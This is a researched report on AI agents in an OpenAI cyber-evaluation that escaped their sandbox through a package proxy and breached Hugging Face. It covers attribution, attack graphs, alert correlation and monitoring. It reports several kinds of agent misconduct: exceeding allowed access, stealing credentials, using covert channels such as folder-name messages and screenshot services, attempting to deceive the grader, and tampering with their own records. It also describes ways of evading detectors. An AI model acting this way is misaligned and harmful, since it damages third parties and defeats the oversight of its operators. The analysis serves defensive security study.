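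The link came from OpenAI's investigation of its own proxy. After the alert of 19 July, responders found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had stolen the proxy's signing key using a file stored at Organization 1. The responders analysed this file and identified the customer account the agents had been using. They preserved the account's contents and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

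On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could *rotate* these credentials (replace them and disable the old ones). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

This was a strong hint, though not proof. Hugging Face had also begun rotating other secrets as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not necessarily a stolen one. OpenAI writes that the overlap made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. Two further matches made the case much stronger:

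- The hostname of OpenAI's package proxy appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, which tied the intrusion to a server in OpenAI's research environment.
- The same Organization 1 account also appeared there. It belonged to a customer with no known role in either company's work, so a coincidence was very unlikely.

Hugging Face therefore already had a clue that led to OpenAI, the internal hostname of an OpenAI server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether an outsider could have told whose server it was from a name that may mean nothing to anyone except its owner. OpenAI could recognise the server immediately, but only after Hugging Face mentioned it.

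### When OpenAI realised

Reuters gives an earlier date, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Two people told the agency that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face published its disclosure, that its agent was the source. If they are right, OpenAI already knew of its involvement when it approached Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, and kept this from Hugging Face for about four days.

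Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI told Reuters the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's later technical report supports the date of 20 July with a detailed sequence of alerts and findings. The rush to stop ExploitGym on 19 July also makes more sense if OpenAI had not already known for three days that ExploitGym agents were responsible.

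Hugging Face's statement is consistent with OpenAI's date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 22 July that Hugging Face had learned of OpenAI's responsibility only that week. But OpenAI could have known before Hugging Face did. The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, cannot settle the question because their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process. The evidence favours 20 July, but it comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in the later date.

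### How long it took

The delays below use OpenAI's date for the match. Where the sources give only a day, the figures are in whole days.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first observation, about 26 May | Match, 20 July | About 55 days |
| Network-scan alert, 27 June | Match, 20 July | 23 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | Match, 20 July | 12 days |
| First disclosure by a Hugging Face worker, 11 July, 04:38 | Last recorded action, 13 July, 14:14 | About 58 hours |
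| Containment at Hugging Face, 13 July | Match, 20 July | 7 days |
| Public disclosure, 16 July | Match, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Match, 20 July | Less than 36 hours |

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted 58 hours, including the time before the company's software had enough signals to connect. That figure does not show how quickly staff would have acted if the system had paged them. The agents first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 on 11 July, so an alert triggered only by running code could have shortened the attack by at most 46 hours.

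The seven days between containment and attribution mattered because Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them at their source. OpenAI writes that its agents turned to the company's internal networks again between 13 and 19 July. They gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had contained its part of the attack.

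The FBI also knew of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed its own part in it, according to the Reuters account in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. In its published account, OpenAI attributes its discovery of the connection to the exchange about credentials, not to law enforcement.

Stopping the models took longer than identifying them. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of internal models involved, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI then found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

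## How can parts that are each secured form an insecure whole?

The network rules around OpenAI's sandbox worked as intended in July, but they limited only which machines the sandbox could contact, not what those machines could contact in turn.

Transitive access can extend over several steps. If a sandbox may contact service A, and A may contact service B, then anyone in the sandbox who can make A send requests of their choosing can reach B. If they can make B do the same, they can also reach anything B may contact. The sandbox's real reach is everything that can be reached by repeating this step (in mathematics, the *transitive closure* of the permitted connections), even if its list of permitted destinations has only one entry.

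An attacker with full control of an intermediary also gets any credentials stored there. GitLab notes that the same structure exists wherever an organisation runs untrusted code behind a list of permitted destinations, for example on automated build machines.

### The confused deputy

The general problem is much older than AI agents. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory and wrote optional debugging output to any file the user named. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write in that directory so that it could keep the statistics, but the company's billing records were there too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there,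 so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission, and to notice this they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler ran with both the user's permissions and its own, and had no way to indicate which a request relied on.

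Two of the July steps follow this pattern. The package proxy fetched addresses that agents supplied, and Hugging Face's dataset worker opened a file specified in a stranger's dataset. The worker is closer to Hardy's case, but Hardy's user could only destroy a file this way, while the agents could read one that contained credentials.

Hardy explains that checking the names callers supply works badly as a remedy, because some users have good reasons to name files in other directories and the set of sensitive files keeps changing. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hugging Face's loader had such a check, but it covered remote addresses and missed local files.

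Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They also proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, so switching between the two takes more than rewriting a list of permissions.

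Capabilities would have helped with only part of the July attack. They address the case where a program uses its own permission for someone else's purpose, but the agents also held leaked tokens that worked for anyone who presented them. Hardy adds that some systems that combined capabilities with older mechanisms had the drawbacks of both, and argues that capabilities have to be the foundation. One company can rebuild its own systems on that foundation, but nobody can do it for several companies at once.

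### Joining two secure systems

Proofs show that the same problem occurs between whole systems. Much of the theory concerns *noninterference*, the requirement that nothing done by users who may handle secrets (High) affects what users who may not (Low) see.

Anderson's chapter *Multilevel Security*, from the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives a small example of how this can fail. With single bits it works as follows. A device takes two secret bits, H1 and H2, and generates a random bit R. It publishes

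L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It also passes R to High users through a separate output, H3. A Low user sees only L, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, and so learns nothing.

Now someone runs a cable from H3 back to H2. The second input is then R, so the device publishes H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R. The two Rs cancel, which leaves H1, the secret. The cable looked harmless too, since it only carried High data from one High socket to another.

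McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, drew attention to this problem and proposed a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that does survive when systems are joined. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out how several related properties behave when two systems that both have the property are connected in series or with feedback:

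| Property | What it requires | Survives in series | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible Low history can occur together with any possible High history | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all High activity from a run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any possible Low history can occur with any possible High inputs | Yes | Not in general |

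Feedback between the parts is the main cause. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when systems are joined without feedback, and gave a method for joining them safely when there is feedback. Feedback is hard to avoid in practice, and it is routine on a dataset hub, where users upload a file, read what the hub returns and upload another. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* also shows that the version of noninterference that several practical programming tools currently enforce can fail when two systems run in parallel.

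Separability is preserved in every case in the table, but it forbids Low users from affecting High events at all. McLean notes that this would stop a system from recording Low activity in an audit file meant for High users. A dataset hub could hardly accept such a rule, because its internal machines have to act on strangers' uploads and its staff need logs of what strangers do.

*Safety properties* are easier to combine. A safety property forbids a bad event, such as a stranger reading the hub's credentials, and an investigator can check it against the record of a single run, whereas noninterference depends on which other runs were possible. For example, a system that might output anything reveals nothing about its secrets. If its designers restrict it until the output always repeats the secret, it leaks the secret, even though the original, secure version could have produced every remaining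 run.

McLean describes Abadi and Lamport's principle for combining properties of single runs. Each part's specification states what the part assumes about its surroundings. The part guarantees that nothing bad happens if its inputs stay within set limits, so someone has to check that its neighbours' outputs stay within those limits. Hugging Face, for example, assumed that whoever presented a token was its rightful user, but this stopped being true once tokens had leaked.

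The noninterference results show that even a perfect proof that each part is secure may not prove that the whole is secure. They don't predict the July attack, because none of the owners had proved a noninterference property for its systems or, as far as anyone has reported, tried to.

An old military rule comes closer to the July case. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, led to limits on the range of secrets one machine could hold. A system rated B3 could generally handle Unclassified to Secret data, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. *Multilevel Security* shows that connecting one approved system of each kind at Secret, a level both handle, can break this rule because the pair spans the whole range. This needs no software flaw, and an inspector who checked either machine alone would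 find it within its limit.

### Attack graphs

Defenders can use an *attack graph* to look for such combinations before an attacker does. Its nodes are states of access, such as "can run code on the web server", and its edges are steps that a flaw or a permission allows. An attack is a path from the attacker's starting state to a state the defender wants to prevent. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) treats an attack as the violation of a safety property, so standard verification software can find the paths automatically.

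Sheyner and colleagues described a tool that graphs possible attacks on a network in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The paper distinguishes flaws in individual machines, which ordinary scanners can find, from weaknesses that arise only from the connections between machines. On a test network with two machines behind a firewall and four possible attack steps, the tool found 101 reachable states in about five seconds. With two more machines, four more attack steps and some further flaws, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

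*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made it practical to analyse much larger networks by assuming that an attacker never loses anything by gaining more access. The software can then add facts about what the attacker can do until no more follow, without examining every possible order of steps. It analysed an artificial network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. One of its 24 rules describes transitive access. If an attacker can run code on one machine, and the network lets that machine contact another, the attacker can contact the second machine too.

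In one example, an attacker takes over a web server, uses it to take over a file server, and alters programs stored there that workstations on the internal network run. When an innocent user eventually starts one of these programs, the attacker gains access to the workstation and the project files on it, without needing a flaw in the workstation itself.

A platform with *n* owners has *n* such graphs, G1 to Gn. Let each Gi contain the states that concern owner *i* and the steps that owner *i*'s systems allow, so that every edge belongs to the owner who could remove it. The graph of the whole platform is their union:

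G = G1 ∪ G2 ∪ … ∪ Gn

The owners' graphs share nodes at the trust boundaries. For instance, the node "holds a key for the hub" can be the end of an attack on one owner and the start of an attack on another. If G1 contains a step from *s* to *a*, and G2 contains a step from *a* to *t*, then G has a path from *s* to *t* that neither G1 nor G2 has alone.

### An example with three owners

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent in a sandbox, a benchmark host runs a test harness on the internet, and a hub stores datasets. The host has a key for the hub, which it uses to fetch its own task files. The example is invented, and simpler than the July attack. It has six states:

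- **S**: the agent runs code in the laboratory's sandbox (the start)
- **P**: it can send requests to the internet
- **B**: it runs code in the benchmark host's container
- **K**: it holds the host's key for the hub
- **W**: it holds the credentials of the hub's dataset worker
- **T**: it can read other customers' private datasets (the target)

| Step | Owner | What allows it |
|---|---|---|
| S → P | Laboratory | A flaw lets callers use the package proxy to contact any address |
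| P → B | Benchmark host | The harness accepts submissions from anyone, and a flaw lets a submission run commands |
| B → K | Benchmark host | The container holds the key |
| P → K | Benchmark host | An old public code repository also contains the key |
| K → W | Hub | The key permits uploads, and a flaw in the loader reveals the worker's credentials |
| W → T | Hub | The worker's credentials open every private dataset |
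| K → T | Hub | The key has wider reading rights than the host needs |

Each owner now checks its own graph, and none finds a path from S to T. The laboratory finds that an agent could get from S to P, which would harm the evaluation but not endanger the laboratory's customers. The host finds that a stranger could take over a disposable container and copy a key meant for fetching task files. The hub finds that a stranger on the internet (state P) could not get in, because uploads and private files both require a key. Its graph does have paths from K to T, but the hub regards whoever holds that key as a trusted customer.

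The joined graph has four paths from S to T. The shortest is S → P → K → T, and the longest is S → P → B → K → W → T.

The smallest set of edges that cuts every path is S → P alone. No other single edge cuts them all, because the host and the hub each offer two ways through. Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, confirms the size of this set. It states that the smallest cut has as many edges as the largest set of paths that share no edge, and that number is one here because every path begins with S → P.

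The laboratory cannot tell from its own graph how important the edge S → P is. If the host secured its harness and its key, that edge would no longer help an agent reach the private datasets, but the laboratory's graph would look the same. The hub may overrate the edge W → T, which looks like its worst problem because one set of credentials opens everything, but removing it leaves K → T in place.

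Partial repairs can also give a false sense of security. Suppose the host replaces the key that leaked into the public repository, which removes P → K, and the hub narrows the key's reading rights, which removes K → T. Both repairs are sensible, but the longest path is still open. Either owner could have closed it by making two repairs of its own. The host, for example, could have replaced the key and secured its harness.

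Fixing the proxy protects the hub only from the laboratory's agents. Everyone else on the internet already starts at P, and the smallest cut from there has two edges, either both the host's or both the hub's. The hub therefore can't rely on the laboratory for its defence, even though the laboratory can make the smallest repair that stops this particular attacker.

Counting edges is a simplification, because one decision may remove several. For example, the hub could stop accepting the host's key, which would remove both K → W and K → T but cut off a customer. Sheyner and colleagues allow for this by counting types of attack, each of which may account for many edges. They prove that finding the smallest set of types to block is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also give a quicker method that finds a set that works but may not be the smallest.

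The best place for a detector depends on the whole graph too. In the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, a detector watched traffic between the internet and the two inner machines, but not between those machines. An attacker who chose the best route had a 20% chance of reaching the target unnoticed. Adding a second detector on the target machine reduced this to 16%, while placing it on the link between the machines instead reduced it to 2.5%. The researchers chose the underlying detection rates arbitrarily, so only the comparison matters.

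In July the hub was worse off than in this example. Hugging Face's own systems contained a full path from an uploaded dataset to its internal clusters, so the other owners' graphs added only the steps leading to that path.

### Working without the joined graph

Nobody had a table like the one above in July, and probably nobody could make one. An attack graph lists ways to break into its owner's systems, so the owner has good reason to keep it private. MulVAL also needs a scanner on every machine. Ou and colleagues tried their scanner on PlanetLab, a worldwide research testbed, where they selected 47 machines, managed to install it on 33, and had results from 29 after 15 minutes. A company's production servers would be much harder to include than machines on a network open to researchers.

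A graph of known flaws also leaves out any that are still unknown. It would probably have shown no way through OpenAI's rebuilt proxy, yet agents found one within two days. Steps that relied on leaked tokens would be missing too, because leaked tokens are not software flaws. The 2005 version of MulVAL would also have missed the file-disclosure flaw at Hugging Face, because it had no rules for flaws that only reveal information.

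These objections rule out building a complete graph, and therefore finding its smallest cut. But an owner can still learn a lot from its own graph if it makes pessimistic assumptions about what it doesn't know. Ou and colleagues built this into MulVAL, which can add hypothetical flaws to its analysis. On an artificial network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, checking the effect of any one unknown flaw took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds.

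Testing combinations of flaws takes much more work as chains get longer. By the time the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, they had used at least four flaws: one in the proxy, one in the test harness and two in the dataset loader. With 20 kinds of program, there are 190 pairs to test but 4,845 sets of four. An owner that only wants the worst case can skip the combinations and assume that every service within the attacker's reach will be compromised. Extra access never hurts the attacker in this model, so a single calculation covers chains of any length.

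For a laboratory, the calculation can be very short. Because the sandbox can contact the package proxy, the laboratory assumes that the agent controls the proxy, then lists everything the proxy can contact and every credential it holds. In OpenAI's case, the list of what the proxy could contact would have been the whole internet. OpenAI could have worked this out from the network settings alone, without knowing about the flaw or any other owner's systems.

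By the same reasoning, GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet, and limiting a proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. This limit does not fix the unknown flaw but makes it much less useful. OpenAI went further after 20 July, first denying its research workloads all outgoing access and later removing Artifactory from that environment.

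The hub in the example can do something similar by assuming that anyone with a customer's key may be hostile. It then starts its check at K instead of P and finds both paths to the private datasets without seeing the host's graph.

This method overstates the risk. It assumes that every reachable service is compromised, so most of a well-connected system will look exposed, and an owner with a limited budget still has to decide what to repair first. The benchmark host in the example could assume that its container is compromised and still not know that its key gives access to other customers' data, because only the hub's operator knows what rights that key has.

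## Why do warnings in separate logs not add up to an alarm?

An attack graph shows which routes are open, but not whether anyone is using them. To find that out, owners rely on *detectors*, programs that read telemetry and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. A responder's confidence in an alert should depend on how often the detector is wrong and how rare attacks are.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

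*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the effect of rarity with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it flags.

Axelsson then imagines a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. If ten records make one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are attacks.

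| Attacks the detector catches | False alarms among harmless events | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 2% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 makes nearly every alarm false. Missing almost a third of the attacks hardly changes how much staff can trust an alarm.

Axelsson expected staff to stop believing a detector once half of its alarms were false. There were no experiments on security staff, so this estimate came from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. The attack rate is also an assumption, but attacks would probably make up an even smaller share of log entries at a busier site, since Axelsson expected log volumes to grow faster than attacks.

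### One alert from each of three owners

The same reasoning works for several owners and is simplest to express as odds. A signal's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the signal is during an attack than otherwise. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a laboratory, a benchmark host and a dataset hub each see part of a case, meaning everything one party does in a day. The odds that a case is an attack are 1 to 100,000. Each owner has a detector that alerts in half of all attacks and 1% of harmless cases, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 50.

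| Alerts known | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| One owner's | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Two owners' | 1 to 40 | 2.4% |
| All three | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |

An owner that sees only its own alerts would have to investigate about 2,000 of them to find one attack, so it is right to ignore them. Given all three owners' alerts together, an attack is more likely than not. The three mediocre detectors have a combined likelihood ratio of 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000, compared with 70,000 for the very good detector in the second row of Axelsson's table.

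Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among attacks and, separately, among harmless cases. Within each group, an alert at one owner must not make an alert at another more likely. This condition can easily fail because one harmless event can trigger alerts at several owners. For example, when a popular benchmark gets a new version, an evaluator may download unusual packages, send odd submissions to the test harness and fetch large files from the hub on the same day.

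If something like this set off all three detectors in one harmless case in 1,000, it would account for only a tenth of each owner's false alerts. But three false alerts together would be about 1,000 times as common as the independence assumption implies, and the odds of an attack after all three alerts would be about 1 to 800 instead of 1.25 to 1. Owners can discover such shared causes only by studying their false alerts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that false alerts deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones.

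Dependence between alerts can also make the evidence stronger, because the steps of a chained attack tend to occur together. If every attack that triggers one detector also triggers the other two, all three alerts appear in half of attacks instead of one in eight, and the odds rise to 5 to 1.

### Which alerts belong together

All of this assumes that the three alerts are about the same case, which nobody knows when the alerts sit in separate logs. If each owner has 1,000 alerts a day, pooling them gives 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = one billion possible triples. If one real attack triggered all three detectors that day, only one of those triples is correct.

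Filtering by time alone doesn't narrow down the triples of alerts enough. Keeping only those from the same clock hour still leaves about 1.7 million. The steps of a chained attack may also be days apart, as they were in July, and pooling four days of alerts gives 64 billion triples.

A shared identifier, such as an account name that appears in all three alerts, is much more useful. It is more useful the more values it can take. If there are *N* equally common values, three unrelated alerts match by chance with probability 1/*N*². An identifier with ten values, such as the name of the cloud company the traffic came from, would leave ten million false triples a day. One with 10,000 values would leave ten a day, and one with a million values would leave about one every three years.

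If a perfect identifier linked the logs, the owners could again compare alerts case by case. An owner whose 1% false-alert rate produces 1,000 false alerts a day handles about 100,000 cases a day, and about one of these is an attack. If the signals are independent, three alerts fall on the same case by accident about once every ten days and because of an attack about once every eight. Staff would get an alarm every four or five days, and more than half of the alarms would be real.

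If the owners raised an alarm only when all three detectors gave an alert, they would miss seven attacks out of eight, because each detector independently catches only half of them. If they raised an alarm after any two alerts, they would catch half of all attacks, but staff would face about 30 alarms a day and only about 1 in 60 would be real.

The linking problem exists within a single company too. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a typical attack that triggers separate, individually unremarkable alerts from the email filter, the login system and the firewall. Linking can reduce hundreds of such alerts to one incident. A company that runs all of these systems can at least use the same name for each user in all of them.

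### How identity is lost at a boundary

Owners usually identify the sender of a request by a credential, an account or a network address. An attacker who crosses a trust boundary often changes all three.

Shared credentials, like the one OpenAI's workloads used for the package proxy, make many parties look like one. An attacker using several stolen accounts looks like several people. Each of the 14 Hugging Face tokens OpenAI counted belonged to an account with its own history, and nothing in a token shows that the same party holds the other 13.

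A rented machine's address belongs to the cloud company, which may later reassign it to another customer. Blocking or reporting the address could then affect someone innocent. When agents worked from the container at Modal, their traffic came from a cloud address, not from OpenAI's network.

Attackers can also hide behind public services. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent queried Hugging Face through a website that takes screenshots. The site's browser loaded the data, and the agent read the answer from the screenshot. Hugging Face would have seen a request from a service with many harmless users, and the service would have seen a request for a screenshot. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, points out that attackers who keep moving their control traffic between ordinary public services rarely leave a fixed address for other defenders to look for.

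Clock differences also make it harder to match events across logs. If two owners' clocks are five minutes apart, events three minutes apart can appear in the wrong order, and a detector that requires a theft to precede the use of the stolen item may reject a true match. Investigators can correct a constant difference once they find an event that both owners logged.

Owners can't connect warnings across separate logs if one of them has already deleted the relevant records. OpenAI found that one of its agents had used a leaked Hugging Face token as early as 13 May, 68 days before the two companies matched their evidence. A hub that kept its access logs for 60 days would have deleted its record of that request by then.

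A stolen token, like those that helped link the July investigations, is close to a perfect identifier in the sense above, because two unrelated alerts are very unlikely to contain the same one. It can link two alerts only if both owners recorded it, or a hash of it, and someone compares the records.

### Designs for joining alerts

Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 1991 under the name *collaborative intrusion detection*, in which several monitors combine what they observe. *Taxonomy and Survey of Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Vasilomanolakis, Karuppayah and colleagues, 2015) divides the systems into three designs.

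In a central design, every monitor sends its data to one analysis unit. DIDS, one of the first such systems, assigned identifiers and treated all malicious activity under the same identifier as one attack. This solves the linking problem only in a network where somebody has the authority to assign identifiers. The central unit should be the most accurate because it has all the data, but it becomes a bottleneck as the network grows, and if it fails, the whole system fails. Organisations may also be unwilling to send it private data.

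In a hierarchical design such as GrIDS (1996), each department in a network graphs the connections between its own machines and sends a coarser version to the department above. No department can observe activity outside its own boundary, which protects privacy. But detail is lost at each level, and it may include the identifier that would have linked two alerts. GrIDS may also miss attacks that spread slowly, because it links only events that are close together in time.

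In peer-to-peer designs, the monitors share the analysis instead of having it done centrally. In LarSID, each member lists suspicious network addresses, and the system warns the others once enough members have reported the same one. LarSID can handle large networks, but it can link attacks only if they have a common source or destination address. It would have little to match if an attacker reached each owner from a different address, as the July agents often could.

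A member can also ask its peers about one suspicious event instead of pooling everything. *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2010) models a network in which a detector sends details of suspicious traffic to selected peers, and each replies with a diagnosis. The model estimates how many peers the detector must consult to reach a chosen level of accuracy. Because the detector asks about a specific case, nobody has to search a billion triples. But a peer's logs can add evidence only if they contain something that matches that case.

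Every design depends on honest members, because someone who takes over a monitor can invent alerts or hold back real ones. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues describe systems that score members by their past behaviour, and a "sleeper" attack in which a member behaves well until the others trust it. In July, agents had administrator control of OpenAI's package proxy, so a shared system that relied on the proxy's reports would have relied partly on the attackers.

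It is hard to tell which design works best. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues found no published measurement of detection accuracy for most of the systems, and they based their own accuracy ratings largely on how much of the data each design can analyse. HIDE, a hierarchical design and one of the systems with test results, had difficulty detecting attacks that produce little traffic.

### A recent test on multi-step attacks

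Newer research offers better measurements, mostly for detectors that follow an attack through its steps. *DeepChronos* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that analyses *flows*, records of traffic between two addresses. A neural network estimates whether a flow is malicious. Written rules then check whether the flow fits a known step, such as scanning or data theft, and whether the required earlier steps have occurred. The detector keeps a separate history for the addresses involved and deletes it after a set period without activity. By default, it raises an alarm only when the same history contains at least two different steps.

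On AIT-LDS V2, a public dataset of simulated attacks, the best version detected 99.0% of attack flows and wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 harmless ones. A comparable neural network without the rules detected 98.8% but wrongly flagged 18 in 10,000. Using the order of the steps therefore removed most of the false alerts.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 is high when attacks are rare. If attack flows were as rare as attack events in Axelsson's example, only about 6% of the flagged flows would be attacks. Requiring alerts on two steps before raising an alarm should increase that share, as long as the false alerts don't have a common cause.

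In another experiment, closer to the situation at a trust boundary, Burkow and colleagues erased the recorded history for 30% of the attack's second-step flows, as if the detector had missed the first step. With its original rules, the detector misclassified 514 second-step flows. When the researchers changed the rules to accept a second step without a first, it missed only 13, but its accuracy score for the fourth step fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

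An attacker who reaches a new owner's systems from a new address has no history in that owner's logs. The owner can require evidence of earlier steps before raising an alarm, and miss the attack, or it can raise an alarm on later steps alone and lose some of the benefit of knowing the order of an attack's steps.

A company would probably get worse results in practice. The history held the true earlier steps, except where the researchers erased it, rather than the detector's own guesses, so one mistake could not lead to another. The detector also struggled with unfamiliar attacks. When trained on one scenario and tested on a variation of it, the best version scored only 0.03 for the fourth step, on the same scale. Burkow and colleagues did not test attackers who change their behaviour to avoid detection.

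*S-DAPT-2026* (2026) relies on similar conditions. It raises a full alarm only after five linked steps within a fixed time window, and partial alarms after fewer. It groups alerts by shared details such as the infected machine, but alerts from different machines with different owners would have no such detail in common. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) reports good results against real attacks in a test environment and lists collaborative detection as further work.

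### When AI agents attack

Each intrusion in Axelsson's example left ten log records. According to noze, the agents left 7,677 recoverable actions on the busiest day in July, or one every 11 seconds on average.

With so much activity, even a detector with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of noticing each action would have had a 99.95% chance of raising at least one alert that day. Agents are therefore likely to set off some alert, but recognising its importance is harder, as both companies found in July.

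Thousands of failed attempts should be useful evidence of an attack, since ordinary users rarely fail that often. But many detectors count failures per account or per address, and agents can spread theirs across several. A rule that alerts after 100 failures an hour from one address would miss 1,000 failures from 50 short-lived sandboxes with separate addresses, because each sandbox would account for only 20.

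Many alerts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The July agents mostly ran on one model and shared their methods, so hundreds of alerts might reflect one technique copied by many agents. Treating four copies of one alert as independent, each with the likelihood ratio of 50 used earlier, would turn odds of 1 to 100,000 into more than 60 to 1. A faulty but harmless script could easily produce four copies.

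Elastic lists habits that may help responders recognise an agent, such as repeating commands that have already succeeded, following a skilful attack with a malformed command, and mentioning its benchmark in searches. Responders could use these habits to link alerts even after the attacker has changed accounts and machines. They would be weak evidence at a hub that hosts CyberGym, where ordinary researchers also search for benchmark names. Elastic recommends using the habits as context and basing alerts on outcomes such as credential theft or a connection to an unusual destination.

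Any system that exchanges alerts at intervals has trouble with fast attacks. DOMINO, one of the designs in the 2015 survey, sent alerts hourly. On the busiest day in July, recovered actions averaged about 320 an hour, and the agents received a worker's credentials only three minutes after uploading a malicious dataset.

Responders also have less time to wait for more evidence. Acting on every alert is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting on a signal. A long wait is reasonable against a slow intruder, but the July agents spread from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

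Language models can read alerts faster than people can, and Elastic sells a tool that uses them to assemble alerts into attack chains. Elastic tested the tool on a simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, using mock data based on public reports. The tool connected the stages from the malicious dataset to the theft of credentials. Finding the same chain among thousands of unrelated alerts would be much harder, and Elastic has a commercial interest in the result. Such a tool can also only link the alerts it receives, and Hugging Face does not report receiving any from OpenAI, Modal or Organization 1 during the attack.

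## Could one owner alone have stopped the attack?

No owner saw the whole chain in July, but each had at least one weakness that it could have fixed without knowing anything about the others. The lack of a full view may therefore not fully explain the attack. One way to test that explanation is to consider what the agents could still have done if each weakness had been repaired.

### OpenAI's proxy and monitoring

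The shared proxy credential is the easiest case to judge, because OpenAI withdrew it from research workloads in the rebuild of 5 and 6 July, and agents still reached the internet on 8 July through a different flaw. According to OpenAI, they also made a new message board by writing messages into folder names, and got the rebuilt server to issue year-long access tokens without a login. Giving each run its own credential would have made requests easier to trace, but the June flaw would presumably have worked with any valid credential.

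The proxy's outgoing connection mattered more. If a separate firewall had limited the proxy to package registries, a flaw in the proxy would not have let agents contact the CyberGym application or Hugging Face. The agents might still have found another way out. In May, agents had written to Hugging Face through OpenAI's web cache, although not every workload had access to it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a less obvious route that the security company Check Point demonstrated in ChatGPT's code sandbox. The sandbox blocked web requests but allowed domain-name lookups, which could carry commands in and results out. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026.

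Some practitioners would have removed the connection. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such tests belong in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". An air gap would have stopped the July attack at its first step, whatever flaws the proxy had. It is also practical for some benchmarks, since Inspect Evals' version of CyberGym already gives the agent no internet access. But it is less convenient for researchers. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests in *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) that engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug in there.

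OpenAI could also have read what its agents were writing. It has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and says the current system would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If this is right, OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face without outside information.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automated grader. Some tried to tamper with their own records, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its monitors read. However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring system after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and it does not publish a false-alarm rate. The monitor also has to distinguish unauthorised hacking from the hacking that ExploitGym's tasks require.

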